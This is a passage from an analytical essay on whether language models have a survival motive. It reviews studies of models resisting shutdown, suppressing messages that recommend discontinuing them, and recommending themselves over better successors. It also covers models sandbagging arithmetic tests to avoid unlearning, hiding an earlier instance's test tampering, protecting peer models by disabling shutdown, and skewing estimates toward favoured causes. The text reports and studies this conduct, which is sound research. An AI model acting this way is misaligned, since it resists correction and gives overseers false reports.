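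A survival motive alone can't explain why R resists less as it has more to lose. Frame B might have introduced a competing reason, for instance by describing the system as dangerous, so that destroying it completely seems better than restricting it. Frame B would then be a change of circumstances, not an equivalent reframing. Without such a reason, R's behaviour is much harder to reconcile with a lasting wish to survive than M's is. A slope that only falls from 0.6 to 0.2 is easier to reconcile with that wish, since the second frame might be partly masking the motive.

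### Percentages across people and across runs of one model

If 60 percent of people choose the certain rescue and 40 percent choose the gamble, there are at least two possible explanations. Perhaps 60 percent would choose the rescue every time, or perhaps each person would choose it six times out of ten. A survey that asks each person once can't distinguish between them. Goldin and Reck assume that each person has one definite answer under each wording, which lets them count consistent choosers.

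When a single language model splits 60/40 over 100 runs of one prompt, the same network produces every answer, and the answers differ mainly because of random sampling. The split doesn't separate 60 runs that want to survive from 40 that don't, so the calculation that gave 44 percent can't be done for a single model. In the equation above, a 60 percent chance of resisting means that the agent is slightly past its switching point, by about 0.7 points of stakes if b is 0.6.

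Averages over many models combine differences between models with variation in each model's own answers. In Wang and Zhang's voting experiment, for example, the models voted B in 68.8 percent of trials under the group wording. That average could result if about two-thirds of the models voted B nearly every time, or if every model did so about two-thirds of the time.

Averages can also distort the slope. Ten people might each switch abruptly from complying to resisting, the first when the stakes reach 1, the second when they reach 2, and so on. The group's rate of resistance would then rise by ten percentage points at each level, although nobody becomes gradually more likely to resist. If half of a group has a positive slope and the other half an equally steep negative one, the group may seem indifferent to the stakes.

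Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because an experimenter can give the same model every combination of frame and stakes without it remembering its earlier answers. But one model's answers could still come from a mixture of personas. The first few words it samples might lead it to answer as a loyal assistant in some runs and as a rebellious machine in others, with each persona almost certain of its answer. Sorting the runs by persona and fitting the equation to each group would help test this.

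### Imitation and other explanations of a positive slope

A positive b shows that an agent resists more when it has more to lose, but not why. A model that imitates a person who wants to live will also resist more when that person would have more to lose. If it imitates people well, its switching points will also shift with the wording, as theirs do. Similarly, a novelist who is in no danger can write a character who fights harder for his life than for his possessions.

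To tell the motivated agent from the imitator, the experimenter would need a situation in which the two should act differently, such as one where the character has something to lose and the model has nothing. More runs of the same experiment wouldn't help, because both would behave the same way in all of them.

Other motives can produce a positive slope too. A model motivated only to finish its task will resist a long shutdown more than a short one, because the long one delays the task more. To rule this out, the experimenter has to keep the effect on the task constant while changing what happens to the model.

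### AISI's study of 23 models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, used a related regression in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). The team placed 23 language models in 11 artificial work settings where they could act against people's wishes. In one setting, the model chose which messages a chief executive should see and could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the AI. The team varied 12 features of the settings independently and at random, and collected 628,653 runs.

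Six of the features were "strategic", meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would serve an agent's goals. They included whether the AI faced replacement, whether its goal conflicted with the goals of the people around it, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The others included instructions to act independently, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text. With the baseline written as a, to match the notation above, the regression was

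logit P(misbehaves) = a + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

where each F is a feature and c gives the effect of its current setting.

Järviniemi and colleagues give a good reason to study changes in behaviour as well as how often it occurs. Suppose a new version of a model interferes with its shutdown less often than the old one. The new version might care less about surviving, or it might be more reluctant to interfere with anything people have set up. A weaker wish to survive would lower b in the simpler equation for shutdown, while a general reluctance to interfere would lower a.

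Strategic and non-strategic features explained behaviour about equally well. According to *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, AISI's summary of the study, giving the model a goal and creating a conflict over goals each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. In cases where either had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour 92 percent of the time.

Threats to the AI also tended to increase misbehaviour, but less consistently. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models responded more to prominent features of the story than to the consequences of their actions. They add that their cues about consequences were often subtle and that they don't know what the models believed about them.

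The study's raw counts also allow a comparison of suppression rates at different stakes. In three versions of the setting with the chief executive, the message recommends, respectively, discontinuing the AI, cancelling planned improvements to it, and cancelling its wider rollout. Models suppressed the message in 5.6, 5.1 and 5.0 percent of runs respectively. Claude Opus 4.1, which did so far more often than most, had rates of 22, 23 and 22 percent. If models suppressed the message out of a wish to survive, one would expect a clearly higher rate when it threatened the AI's existence. The comparison is crude, however, because the mix of models differed slightly between versions and most models rarely suppressed the message.

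The study can't provide a switching point for survival. Threat had only three settings: no threat, replacement, and a category that combined milder threats with threats to a different AI. The team also assumed in its regression that each feature had the same effect regardless of the others. It tested a few combinations and found nothing significant, but it could easily have missed an agent like R. Small changes such as rephrasing the user's instructions barely affected behaviour, which is some evidence that models don't react mainly to wording.

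The method also risks circular reasoning. Early versions of the settings typically produced no misbehaviour, so the team revised them until some appeared. If researchers revise a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, some of the revisions will have worked by luck for that exact scenario. Removing the threat will then probably reduce misbehaviour even if the threat did not cause it. The team reduced this risk by trying revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

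The results for goals depend heavily on a few settings. When the team left out four settings in which the misbehaviour was ambiguous, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly among the more capable half of the models. Much of the original effect came from a setting in which a user told the model to email an objection to a purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, as a cautious human assistant might have done, and the team counted this as misbehaviour.

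### Choices between sequences of tasks

A much smaller experiment looked at whether models' preferences between tasks add up. The experimenter took twelve tasks, including designing a deep-sea creature, planning to sabotage nuclear power plants and doing nothing, and asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 which of two they would rather do. The models only chose and did not have to carry out the tasks. The analysis used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option *i* a rating r_i such that

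logit P(chooses *i* over *j*) = r_i − r_j

with doing nothing fixed at zero. A positive rating therefore means that the model usually prefers the task to doing nothing.

Each model answered in two formats, either writing freely or filling in a structured form that forced a choice. Ratings were positive for tasks a model seemed to prefer to doing nothing and negative for tasks it seemed to avoid. Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models, but its size sometimes differed a lot between formats. The two formats aren't quite equivalent framings, because models that wrote freely could refuse to choose, and often did when they disliked both tasks.

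The experimenter then offered sequences of two tasks, using only the structured form. If ratings add, a task rated 1 followed by a task rated 2 should have a rating of 3. The ratings of sequences rose with the sums of the separate ratings, but the match was far from perfect. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. This couldn't happen if ratings added, because two tasks that are each better than doing nothing would also be better than doing nothing when combined. The pattern could still be coherent, since a person can enjoy one crossword and still prefer an idle afternoon to doing two.

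## Context-dependence that is compatible with a motive

Someone with a steady wish to live behaves differently in different situations. She ropes herself to the rock on a cliff but not on a footpath, and she goes without food before an operation because her surgeon tells her to. Her wish to live predicts these differences, so they aren't evidence against it. A stable motive would also predict several of the changes that experimenters have found in models' behaviour, though other explanations often predict them too.

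### When the context changes the stakes

A self-directed motive favours different outcomes depending on who has it, so reversing the roles should reverse the choice. For example, two finalists for a job may each sincerely argue that she is the better choice. If they swapped places, they would swap arguments, but each would still want the job for herself.

Migliarini and colleagues gave each model every upgrade scenario twice, once as the incumbent system and once as the newcomer. The newcomer's average score across three to five tests is up to five points higher than the incumbent's, and typically about two points higher. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends itself in both roles. The team built the prompts from many interchangeable sentences, so the wording of one phrase is unlikely to explain the results.

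The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast. It had little to do with general ability, since GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 percent and its predecessor GPT-5.1 only 20.3 percent. A model answering at random would recommend the other system in both roles as often as it recommended itself. Of the six models with a full breakdown, five recommended the other system in both roles in 1 percent of scenarios or fewer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 24 percent.

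Migliarini and colleagues treat giving the same answer in both roles as the mark of a rational agent. That is a fair standard for an impartial adviser, but an agent that wanted to survive would fail it. Suppose an agent weighs the newcomer's lead *g* against the cost of switching systems, *c*, and also gives its own survival a value *v*, with all three measured in test points. It will recommend the upgrade

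- as the incumbent, if *g* > *c* + *v*
- as an outside evaluator, if *g* > *c*
- as the newcomer, if *g* > *c* − *v*.

If *c* is 1 and *v* is 2, the incumbent accepts replacement only when the newcomer leads by more than 3 points. The evaluator switches at a lead of 1 point, and the newcomer always recommends itself. The value of survival stays the same throughout, but it counts against the upgrade for the incumbent and in favor of it for the newcomer.

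The results from the neutral control, in which the model answered as an outside evaluator, fit the inequalities well. The verdicts gpt-oss-20b gave as evaluator mostly matched its verdicts as incumbent when the newcomer's lead was small, and its verdicts as newcomer when the lead was larger. Overall, its verdicts as evaluator matched those it gave as newcomer in about 81 percent of scenarios and those it gave as incumbent in about 51 percent. For the Instruct version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the figures were about 87 and 32 percent. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from incumbents resisting replacement. The inequalities also predict this whenever switching costs are low, because an honest evaluator would then usually recommend the upgrade.

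### Self-interest or advocacy

A lawyer who represents a landlord on Monday and a tenant on Tuesday will also reverse her arguments, though she has no personal stake in either case. A model may likewise argue for whichever side the prompt assigns it. The inequalities would be the same, with *v* as the weight the model gives to that side.

The neutral control can't separate these explanations, because the evaluator has neither a self to protect nor a side to argue. It does rule out mere caution about upgrades, since the same model is less cautious as an evaluator. Some smaller models didn't understand that "your system" referred to them, and they chose much as a neutral evaluator would. This result doesn't separate the explanations either, because an advocate who didn't know which side she was on would also choose that way.

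Some details suggest that the models were arguing as advocates for an assigned role. A few prompts required the model to speak as the system described, and one question was whether the company should "fight to retain it". In one published reasoning trace, a model writes that the new system is better on all four tests, then adds a reminder to mention stability and integration costs to argue for retention, which reads like preparation for a legal brief. Longer reasoning also reduced the effect. The self-preservation rate of gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8 percent on its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9 percent on its highest. This might be expected if the model stopped playing its part after thinking about the question, but a person who wanted a job might also argue less selfishly after reflection, so the drop is weak evidence either way.

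None of the paper's controls has the model argue for a side other than itself. A prompt could easily add this condition by casting the model as a consultant for the incumbent's manufacturer, with the same scores and question. If the model defended its client's system as strongly as it defends "itself", advocacy would be enough to explain the reversal. If it defended the client's system much less, self-interest would become more plausible, though the model might still be imitating a character who wants to survive.

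To make the stakes more vivid, one variation added a warning that the losing system would be shut down or permanently decommissioned. The table gives the self-preservation rate for three models with this and other additions to the prompt. Qwen's Thinking version, unlike its Instruct version, reasons before it answers.

| Added to the prompt | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | gpt-oss-20b |
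|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% | 54.8% |
| The losing system will be shut down | 78.0% | 23.9% | 50.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% | 36.5% |
| A competing model is answering the same question | 81.4% | 38.9% | 60.2% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% | 56.7% |
| This is an evaluation of self-preservation instincts | 83.0% | 24.6% | 57.7% |
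| Put the company's utility before personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% | 38.2% |
| Willingly accept replacement by a superior model | 32.1% | 3.2% | 12.2% |

The shutdown warning made little difference to two of the models and, if anything, lowered the rate for the third. This is weak evidence against the view that the models want to survive. However, many of the original prompts already mentioned shutting the old system down, so the warning may have added no new information. Differences of ten or fifteen points for Qwen's Thinking version also mean little, because its rate varied by about that much between identical runs.

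### Stakes that lie outside the agent

A wish to do good can reverse behaviour just as a wish to keep one's job can. A judge at a cake competition who hears that one contestant would give the prize to a hospice may find herself admiring that contestant's cake, whichever cake it is.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to accurately estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In the prompt, the user mentions a bet with a friend, under which an estimate above some threshold sends money to a good cause and one below it sends money to a bad cause. The causes are swapped in half of the runs. An unbiased model's estimates would favor the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58 percent.

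The team then compared eleven wordings of the bet on four models. Most of them changed the bet's consequences, so they can show whether the bias follows the stakes but not whether it survives an equivalent reframing. Gemini remained biased when the bet had no bad cause, when UNICEF replaced the unnamed good cause, when the alternative to a good cause was another round of beers, when losing meant running 200 metres naked, and when the estimate decided whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models were biased in all of these cases except the one with the beers. The naked run produced the highest or nearly the highest bias in every model.

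Five of the wordings named two well-known charities. An agent that cares about good outcomes has little at stake in choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation and Malaria No More, and the models showed no bias between them. Only the Claude models showed a bias in any of these five wordings, preferring Doctors Without Borders to Greenpeace, and UNICEF to the Red Cross.

Most of this variation is what we would expect from an agent that cares how the bet turns out. The beer result is harder to explain, because if Claude skews its estimate to win a donation when the alternative is nothing, it should presumably do the same when the alternative is beer. Each model gave only 180 answers per wording, so the discrepancy may not be very reliable, but it could also mean that mentioning beer makes the bet look less serious. The experiment concerns good causes and embarrassment, so it is at best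 an analogy for how a survival motive might vary.

### When the context changes who counts as oneself

The founder of a family firm may fight a rival's takeover for years and then gladly hand the firm to his daughter. He gives up control either way, but he regards the firm under his daughter as still partly his.

The sentence describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one (the same network after further training) could affect a model similarly. It lowered the self-preservation rate by about 9 points in Qwen's Instruct version and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Migliarini and colleagues infer that models resist a break in identity and resist less when the successor is a continuation of them.

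Another possible explanation is that the sentence lowers the cost of switching, since a modified version of a system that a company already uses is probably easier to install than an unfamiliar one. In the worked example, with the switching cost *c* at 1 and *v* at 2, the agent recommends itself in both roles whenever the newcomer leads by less than 3 points. If the switching cost falls to 0, this happens only for leads below 2 points. The self-preservation rate would drop even though the agent valued its survival as much as before and had not changed what it counted as itself. Giving the neutral evaluator the same sentence would help distinguish these explanations, because an outsider would also respond to a lower switching cost.

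Migliarini and colleagues describe the competitor condition as labelling the successor a competitor. In the actual wording, the company is asking the competing model the same question and will weigh both answers. The condition raised the rate by about 5 points in all three models. The increase may have less to do with identity than with having an opponent, which gives an advocate a reason to argue harder.

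In another version, models appeared under their own names with real test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 percent of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent, although Claude's results were stronger than its own. GPT-5.1 also favoured its successor over outside systems, citing "ecosystem compatibility" among other reasons. This looks like loyalty to models from the same developer, though staying with one supplier can also make business sense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any challenger, including some with weaker results, which suggests that its low self-preservation rate partly reflects deference.

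A test of a different kind of loyalty gives cleaner evidence. Aditya and Gerson gave models a short maths test and a file of notes in which an earlier instance of the same model explained that it had made the questions too easy, so that nobody could accurately assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. The models then had to say whether they had noticed anything suspicious. DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 percent of runs, but in only 7.4 percent when the notes said that a whistleblowing developer had done it. In the other models, this change at most halved the rate of concealment.

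R1 questioned the truth of the notes about equally often in both versions, so it didn't simply trust its earlier self more. Whether it protected its earlier self also depended on the reason for the tampering. When the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, R1 concealed it in only one of 86 runs. In its reasoning, R1 often argued that it was the same model and so shared the same ethical stance, and preventing such sentences from appearing lowered the rate of concealment to 33 percent. People do something similar when they keep a promise they made years ago but feel no obligation to keep a stranger's. The behaviour shows that who a model takes itself to be can change what it does, even when the rest of the situation stays much the same, though it isn't self-preservation.

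### When a competing reason is stronger

A hungry woman who is fasting for Ramadan refuses lunch and eats at sunset, so her refusal is no evidence against her hunger.

Two sentences in the table give models a competing reason. Asking them to put the company's utility first lowered the self-preservation rate by 28 points in Qwen's Instruct version and 17 in gpt-oss-20b. Asking them to accept replacement willingly lowered it by more than 40 points in both. Both drops are compatible with a survival motive that instructions can override, but one would also expect them from any obedient system, with or without such a motive.

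Migliarini and colleagues emphasise that Qwen's Instruct version still favoured itself in 32 percent of scenarios after the instruction to accept replacement. They take this as a sign that self-preservation competes with explicit commands. But the instruction applied only "if a superior model emerges". When the replacement scored only a fraction of a point higher, a model could treat it as not really superior and the instruction as not applying.

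A better test would give the model a reason without telling it what to do. In one variant, the two systems were equally capable, but the incumbent was more likely to write code with security vulnerabilities. If models cared about security, incumbents should have given way more readily. The self-preservation rate fell in three of the six models tested, including a drop from 55 to 37 percent in gpt-oss-20b, and rose in the other three. The rises don't fit the idea that a stronger reason outweighed a self-preservation motive. Perhaps these models gave security little weight, or focused on defending their assigned side and didn't consider it.

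People who know they are being judged have another reason to restrain themselves, as an employee may argue less for her own promotion when her manager is listening. Calling the scenario an evaluation lowered the rate by 13.5 points in Qwen's Thinking version but raised it slightly in the other two models. Telling those two models that the evaluation concerned self-preservation raised it further. Migliarini and colleagues also directly manipulated the internal signal for being tested in a version of Llama 3.3. Strengthening the signal cut the rate from 57 to 40 percent, while suppressing it changed almost nothing, so the signal probably wasn't masking a stronger tendency in this model. Betley and colleagues found a larger effect on the charity bet, where a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced Claude Opus 4.7's bias almost to zero.

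### When the switching point moves but the direction doesn't

When a patient hears how many people survive an operation, she might agree to it if at least 85 in 100 do. When she hears how many die instead, she might agree only if at most 8 in 100 do. Under both wordings, though, better odds make her more willing.

Finding the same pattern in a model requires equivalent wordings. Betley and colleagues used some in a test where a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. They wrote plain, formal and casual versions, varied the company's name, and collected 1,000 answers for each combination. Claude Opus 4.7 put the probability 6.5 points lower when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was another company. The difference was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. All three models favoured Anthropic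 under every wording. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

The effect kept its direction, as the patient's preference for better odds did, although an estimate has no switching point. The effect was less robust in a similar test about whether language models will lead to human-level AI, where Opus 4.6 favoured Anthropic almost only under the plain wording. Some of the bias in the investment question may be legitimate, because a model could read the question as partly about the named company. Betley and colleagues attribute values to the models, but they don't assume that a model pursues them in every context.

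The upgrade scenarios are a second example, although the stable preference there is for the better system, not for survival. In a regression like the earlier one for shutdown, casting gpt-oss-20b as the newcomer instead of the incumbent multiplied its odds of recommending the upgrade by about 30. But the role had no detectable effect on how strongly the model responded to the newcomer's lead. The same was true of Qwen's Instruct version and Mistral's Nemo model. For these models, the role shifted the lead at which they switched to recommending the upgrade, but a larger lead still made that recommendation more likely. In the other three models analysed, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the role also changed the effect of the lead.

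### When a motive was idle

A father playing with his daughter in the garden may show no protectiveness all afternoon until a dog runs at her. He already had the motive to protect her, but no reason to act on it before then.

In Aditya and Gerson's most detailed experiment, a start-up asks Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to make an email to investors as compelling as possible. The company's files include a legal review showing that the start-up's main client, a security agency in Myanmar, uses its product to track the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. Kimi added these concerns to the email in 65 percent of runs. It never did so when the researchers replaced the troubling content with mundane material.

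The fall from 65 percent to zero shows that Kimi wasn't inserting warnings at random, but almost any explanation would predict it, including a habit of reacting to words like "surveillance". Smaller changes are more informative. When the product tracked vehicles instead of people, disclosure fell to 35 percent. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden in the original set-up only reduced disclosure from 65 to 59 percent. But after the researchers had removed several other grounds for concern, the same move reduced it from 19 to 3 percent. The country had apparently been a reason all along, but its effect was hard to see while stronger reasons were present. DeepSeek V3.2 never disclosed in the original set-up, so the behaviour depends on Kimi as well as the prompt.

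Disclosure varied even more with the recipient of the email. It was 88 percent for the company's board, 65 percent for investors and 56 percent for a potential acquirer, but only 29 percent for a reporter, 23 percent for a regulator, 16 percent for an internal newsletter and 11 percent for landlords. Aditya and Gerson think Kimi wants to protect people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. When they asked it about 70 of the runs in which it had warned investors, it gave this reason every time, rather than saying that investors could hold the company to account.

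That explanation is probably incomplete. Stating in the file that investors faced no financial risk reduced disclosure only from 65 to 54 percent. Confidentiality may also matter, since an employee who found such a document would feel free to tell the board but might hesitate to tell a reporter. Landlords have little to lose and little right to know. Together, concern for the recipient and respect for confidentiality explain most of the order. The main surprise is the low figure for the regulator, since a person whose chief concern was the Rohingya would surely want a regulator to know.

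One result doesn't seem to reflect reasons. In a related scenario, the company helped a government move people off their land. Adding a general statement that its operations were lawful cut disclosure from 62 to 33 percent, while an assessment that cited particular statutes cut it only to 46 percent. The specific assessment should have been at least as reassuring, and Aditya and Gerson say they don't know why it wasn't. So Kimi's behaviour, like human choices, fits a set of fairly ordinary concerns, with some unexplained variation.

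### Peers and disguised games

Some results are much harder to classify. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang asked four models to make decisions about shutdown. When each model judged its own case with no mention of other models, GPT-4o acted to preserve itself 1 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 2 percent. These rates rose to 43 and 83 percent when the prompt added other models as peers.

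The model faced its own shutdown both times, so a survival motive alone doesn't explain the jump. The peers may have activated something else. A worker who would accept dismissal quietly may refuse to go when her colleagues are under threat too, out of loyalty or because she no longer feels alone. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* gives this some support, reporting that models, including Gemini 3 Flash, protected other models without being told to, for instance by introducing deliberate errors or disabling shutdown processes. But the mention of peers could also make the prompt resemble a story about machines banding together, which the model might then continue.

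These explanations predict different results when the peers are changed. If the model is acting out of loyalty, the effect should shrink when the shutdown has no consequences for the other models, and it should not appear when the peers are replaced by a printer on the same network. If the figures stayed near 43 and 83 percent whatever happened to the peers, it would be a mistake to attribute them to a previously inactive motive. Until someone runs these tests, the experiment is compatible with a motive but is hardly evidence for one.

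Fairness raises a similar difficulty. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had openly downloadable models divide a sum of money between themselves and another party who had no say. Most offered nearly equal shares, and their aversion to inequality appeared stronger than people's usually is. But when the researchers masked the social setting, for example by presenting the decision as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves.

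People also behave differently in these two settings. Someone who splits a restaurant bill evenly with a friend doesn't expect a currency exchange to split its profits with her. If the masked prompt led models to overlook the other party, or to think that ordinary commercial rules applied, it changed the situation as they understood it, and they could have cared about fairness throughout. But if they understood that the other party would end up with less, and that only the description had changed, their concern for fairness was weaker than it had seemed.

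Cook and colleagues raise a third possibility, that a model chooses an even split because it predicts that people will approve. The models' reasoning shows that they often recognise well-known economic games, and training rewards them for answers that people approve of. A child may similarly share her sweets only when a teacher is in the room. The model's choice would still be a fairly orderly response to context, but its motive would be a wish for approval.

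### Status

Wanting approval is close to wanting status, but the nearest experimental evidence comes from bargaining games and is rather indirect. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Economists often describe a player's concerns with the formula

U = *x* − α·max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β·max(*x* − *y*, 0)

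where *x* is the player's own payoff and *y* is the other player's. The number α, often called envy, measures how much she minds being behind. The number β, called guilt, measures how much she minds being ahead. Someone who wanted to outrank others should have a high α and a low β, or even a negative β if she enjoyed being ahead.

In people, α (envy) is usually larger than β (guilt), but models have tended to show the opposite. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found more guilt and less envy in the models it tested than in people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma accepted any positive offer and had a β of about 0.54. A β above 0.5 is enough to produce equal splits. If Gemma is ahead and hands over £1, it loses £1 but narrows the gap by £2, which is worth 2 × 0.54, or £1.08, so by the formula it is £0.08 better off.

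This is some evidence against a motive to be richer than others, but only weak evidence against a status motive. Money in a two-player game brings very little respect, and generosity may bring more. Developers also train models to be considerate, which could hide a wish for rank or replace it. A more direct test could adapt the experiment by Huberman and colleagues in which people gave up money for applause. A model could choose between a higher score on a task and a lower score with public recognition. The experimenter could vary the difference between the scores and the number of people who will see the recognition. If the model still chose recognition after learning that nobody would see it, it would be responding to the word rather than the prospect of respect.

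## Context-dependence that counts against a motive

Some language models behave rather like Felix, who recoils from the word "die" but drinks from bottles marked "fatal". They respond to a cue in the prompt even though the threat to them hasn't changed, act the same way however much they could lose, or change their answers when an experimenter relabels the options. Models also report clear preferences between outcomes but make no extra effort to bring about the outcomes they prefer. Such behaviour can count against a motive in a way that an ordinary framing effect doesn't, provided nothing else in the experiment explains it.

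### Doing badly on purpose

Gerson and Aditya, who also ran the investor-email experiments, studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The model had to answer arithmetic questions and came across a documentation file. According to the file, the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 percent, and would instead train it to forget what it knew about arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 can score close to 100 percent, but it scored 50 percent or less in about 60 percent of runs. OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6 percent.

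This underperformance looks like an attempt to protect the model's abilities or its chance of being deployed, but it could also be obedience. R1's reasoning often quoted another sentence, which began "We want to determine whether you can be deployed". A model that reads this and then learns that only low scorers will be deployed may conclude that the user wants a low score. An obedient model would then underperform even if it had no interest in its own future.

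Gerson and Aditya tested this with *prompt counterfactuals*, rerunning an experiment with a feature of the prompt or environment changed to see whether that feature caused the behaviour. In one version, they removed the sentence about deployment, lengthened the documentation and marked the section on consequences as for developers only. R1 then underperformed in 6.5 percent of runs. In another, they removed the same sentence and moved the threat into a list of past edits at the bottom of the file, with a note that the policies still applied but that models weren't meant to see them. R1's rate fell to 4.2 percent and o3's fell to zero.

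The developers' threat was the same throughout, so a model that sandbagged to escape it should have kept sandbagging. Gerson and Aditya infer that neither model cared enough about the consequences to underperform, though they acknowledge that R1 might care more about other consequences.

However, the edits also made the threat less prominent. R1 had a longer file to read, and the threat appeared either under a label telling models to ignore it or among old edits at the end. Someone who wants to live might still miss a dangerous clause on page 40 of a contract and sign it. The edits would have reduced sandbagging both in a model that was confused about the user's wishes and in one that cared about the threat but overlooked it.

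Another variation left the threat where it was and added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure the model's maximum mathematical ability. R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs (35 percent). In some of these runs, R1 mentioned the new sentence in its reasoning but concluded that it had to avoid doing too well in order to be deployed. The researchers think the sentence didn't change how R1 interpreted its instructions because R1 gave the documentation more weight. That could be right, but a model that wanted to be deployed might reason in the same way. An experiment could test the two explanations by varying both how clearly the user's wishes are stated and how prominent the threat is. If R1 stopped sandbagging whenever the user's wishes were clear, even with a prominent threat, confusion would be the better explanation.

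The conclusion is less secure for o3. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study that ran many more variations of a similar test, found that o3 seemed to underperform at least partly to avoid the consequences. One of its authors publicly objected that confusion couldn't explain all the results, because o3 had sandbagged under many prompts that lacked the sentence about deployment, but not when a high score led to an unrelated consequence. One of the pair accepted that this answered an important objection and regretted stating the conclusion about o3 so strongly.

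The same critic warned that some change to the prompt will nearly always make a misbehaviour disappear, probably even in a model trained to sandbag. If investigators try enough changes, a single disappearance shows very little. Gerson and Aditya developed their edits on R1 and applied them unchanged to o3, so they hadn't searched for a prompt that would stop the misbehaviour in o3. Even so, a large set of variations in which the behaviour changes with the consequences is better evidence than two in which it vanishes. The case against a motive is therefore fairly good for R1 and unsettled for o3.

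### What perfect compliance rules out

Clearer instructions had an even larger effect in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's re-examination of Palisade's shutdown experiment. In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when it learned that requesting the next one would shut it down. They counted it as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately. In the last row of the table, the request to shut down came after the model had submitted its answers. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

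| Instructions about shutdown | Complied |
|---|---|
| None in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down now that the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

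A model that shows no resistance in 1,000 runs may still have a small probability of resisting. If that probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls below 5 percent once *p* is above about 0.3 percent, so we can be fairly confident that Gemini would resist less than about 0.3 percent of the time under the same prompt. For 500 runs the limit is about 0.6 percent. These limits don't extend to other prompts. Palisade's own attempt to clarify the instructions left some resistance, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their clarification would work everywhere.

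The limits are also weak evidence about stakes sensitivity. In the equation used earlier, logit P(resist) = a_f + b·s, a clear instruction could lower a_f without changing b. Suppose an agent has b = 0.6, like the invented agent M, but a clear instruction lowers a_f to −14. With the stakes at 10, its logit is −8, so it resists about once in 3,000 runs. An experimenter who ran the test 1,000 times would probably see perfect compliance, even though this agent responds to the stakes as strongly as M does.

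A commenter on the post argued similarly that models recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals, but care more about following explicit instructions. The instruction would then mask the motive, much as packing keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that their results and Palisade's are compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation, but that the experiment is too noisy to measure one.

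If an instruction is masking a wish to survive, weakening the instruction should bring back resistance, and the resistance should grow with how much the model could lose. Gemini did resist again under the weaker instruction, failing to comply in 16 percent of runs. But the weaker instruction also gave the model more reason to finish its maths problems, and in those runs it always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress in its reasoning.

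The team raised the stakes only under the clearest instruction, where an effect would be hardest to see. Raising them under the prompt with 84 percent compliance would have been a better test. If the threat of being wiped added three points of stakes for an agent with b = 0.6, resistance under that prompt would rise from 16 to about 54 percent. A few hundred runs would be more than enough to detect that change. If resistance stayed at 16 percent, the masking reply would look much weaker.

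The last row of the table is better evidence against a survival motive than the row about being wiped. Once the task is over, a model that cares only about the task loses nothing by shutting down, while a model that wants to survive has as much to lose as before. All three models complied every time, even though the prompt in this version didn't give shutdown priority over anything. Even if the request outweighed a wish to survive, a wish that gives way to every simple request would explain almost nothing about what these models do.

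The models might also have doubted that the threat was real. Gemini's reasoning sometimes showed *evaluation awareness*, or recognition that it was probably being tested. In the runs where it failed to comply, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge 33 percent of the time without a warning and 89 percent of the time with one. A model that doesn't believe it will be wiped has no reason to try to prevent it, so disbelief could explain the perfect compliance. Disbelief could also explain some of the earlier resistance, since the models may have assumed that getting round the shutdown was part of the puzzle, as an escape room player might if told that taking a key would end the game.

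These three models have also been superseded. The results count against their having had a survival motive strong enough to compete with an ordinary request, but leave open whether they had a weaker one.

### Stakes that make no difference

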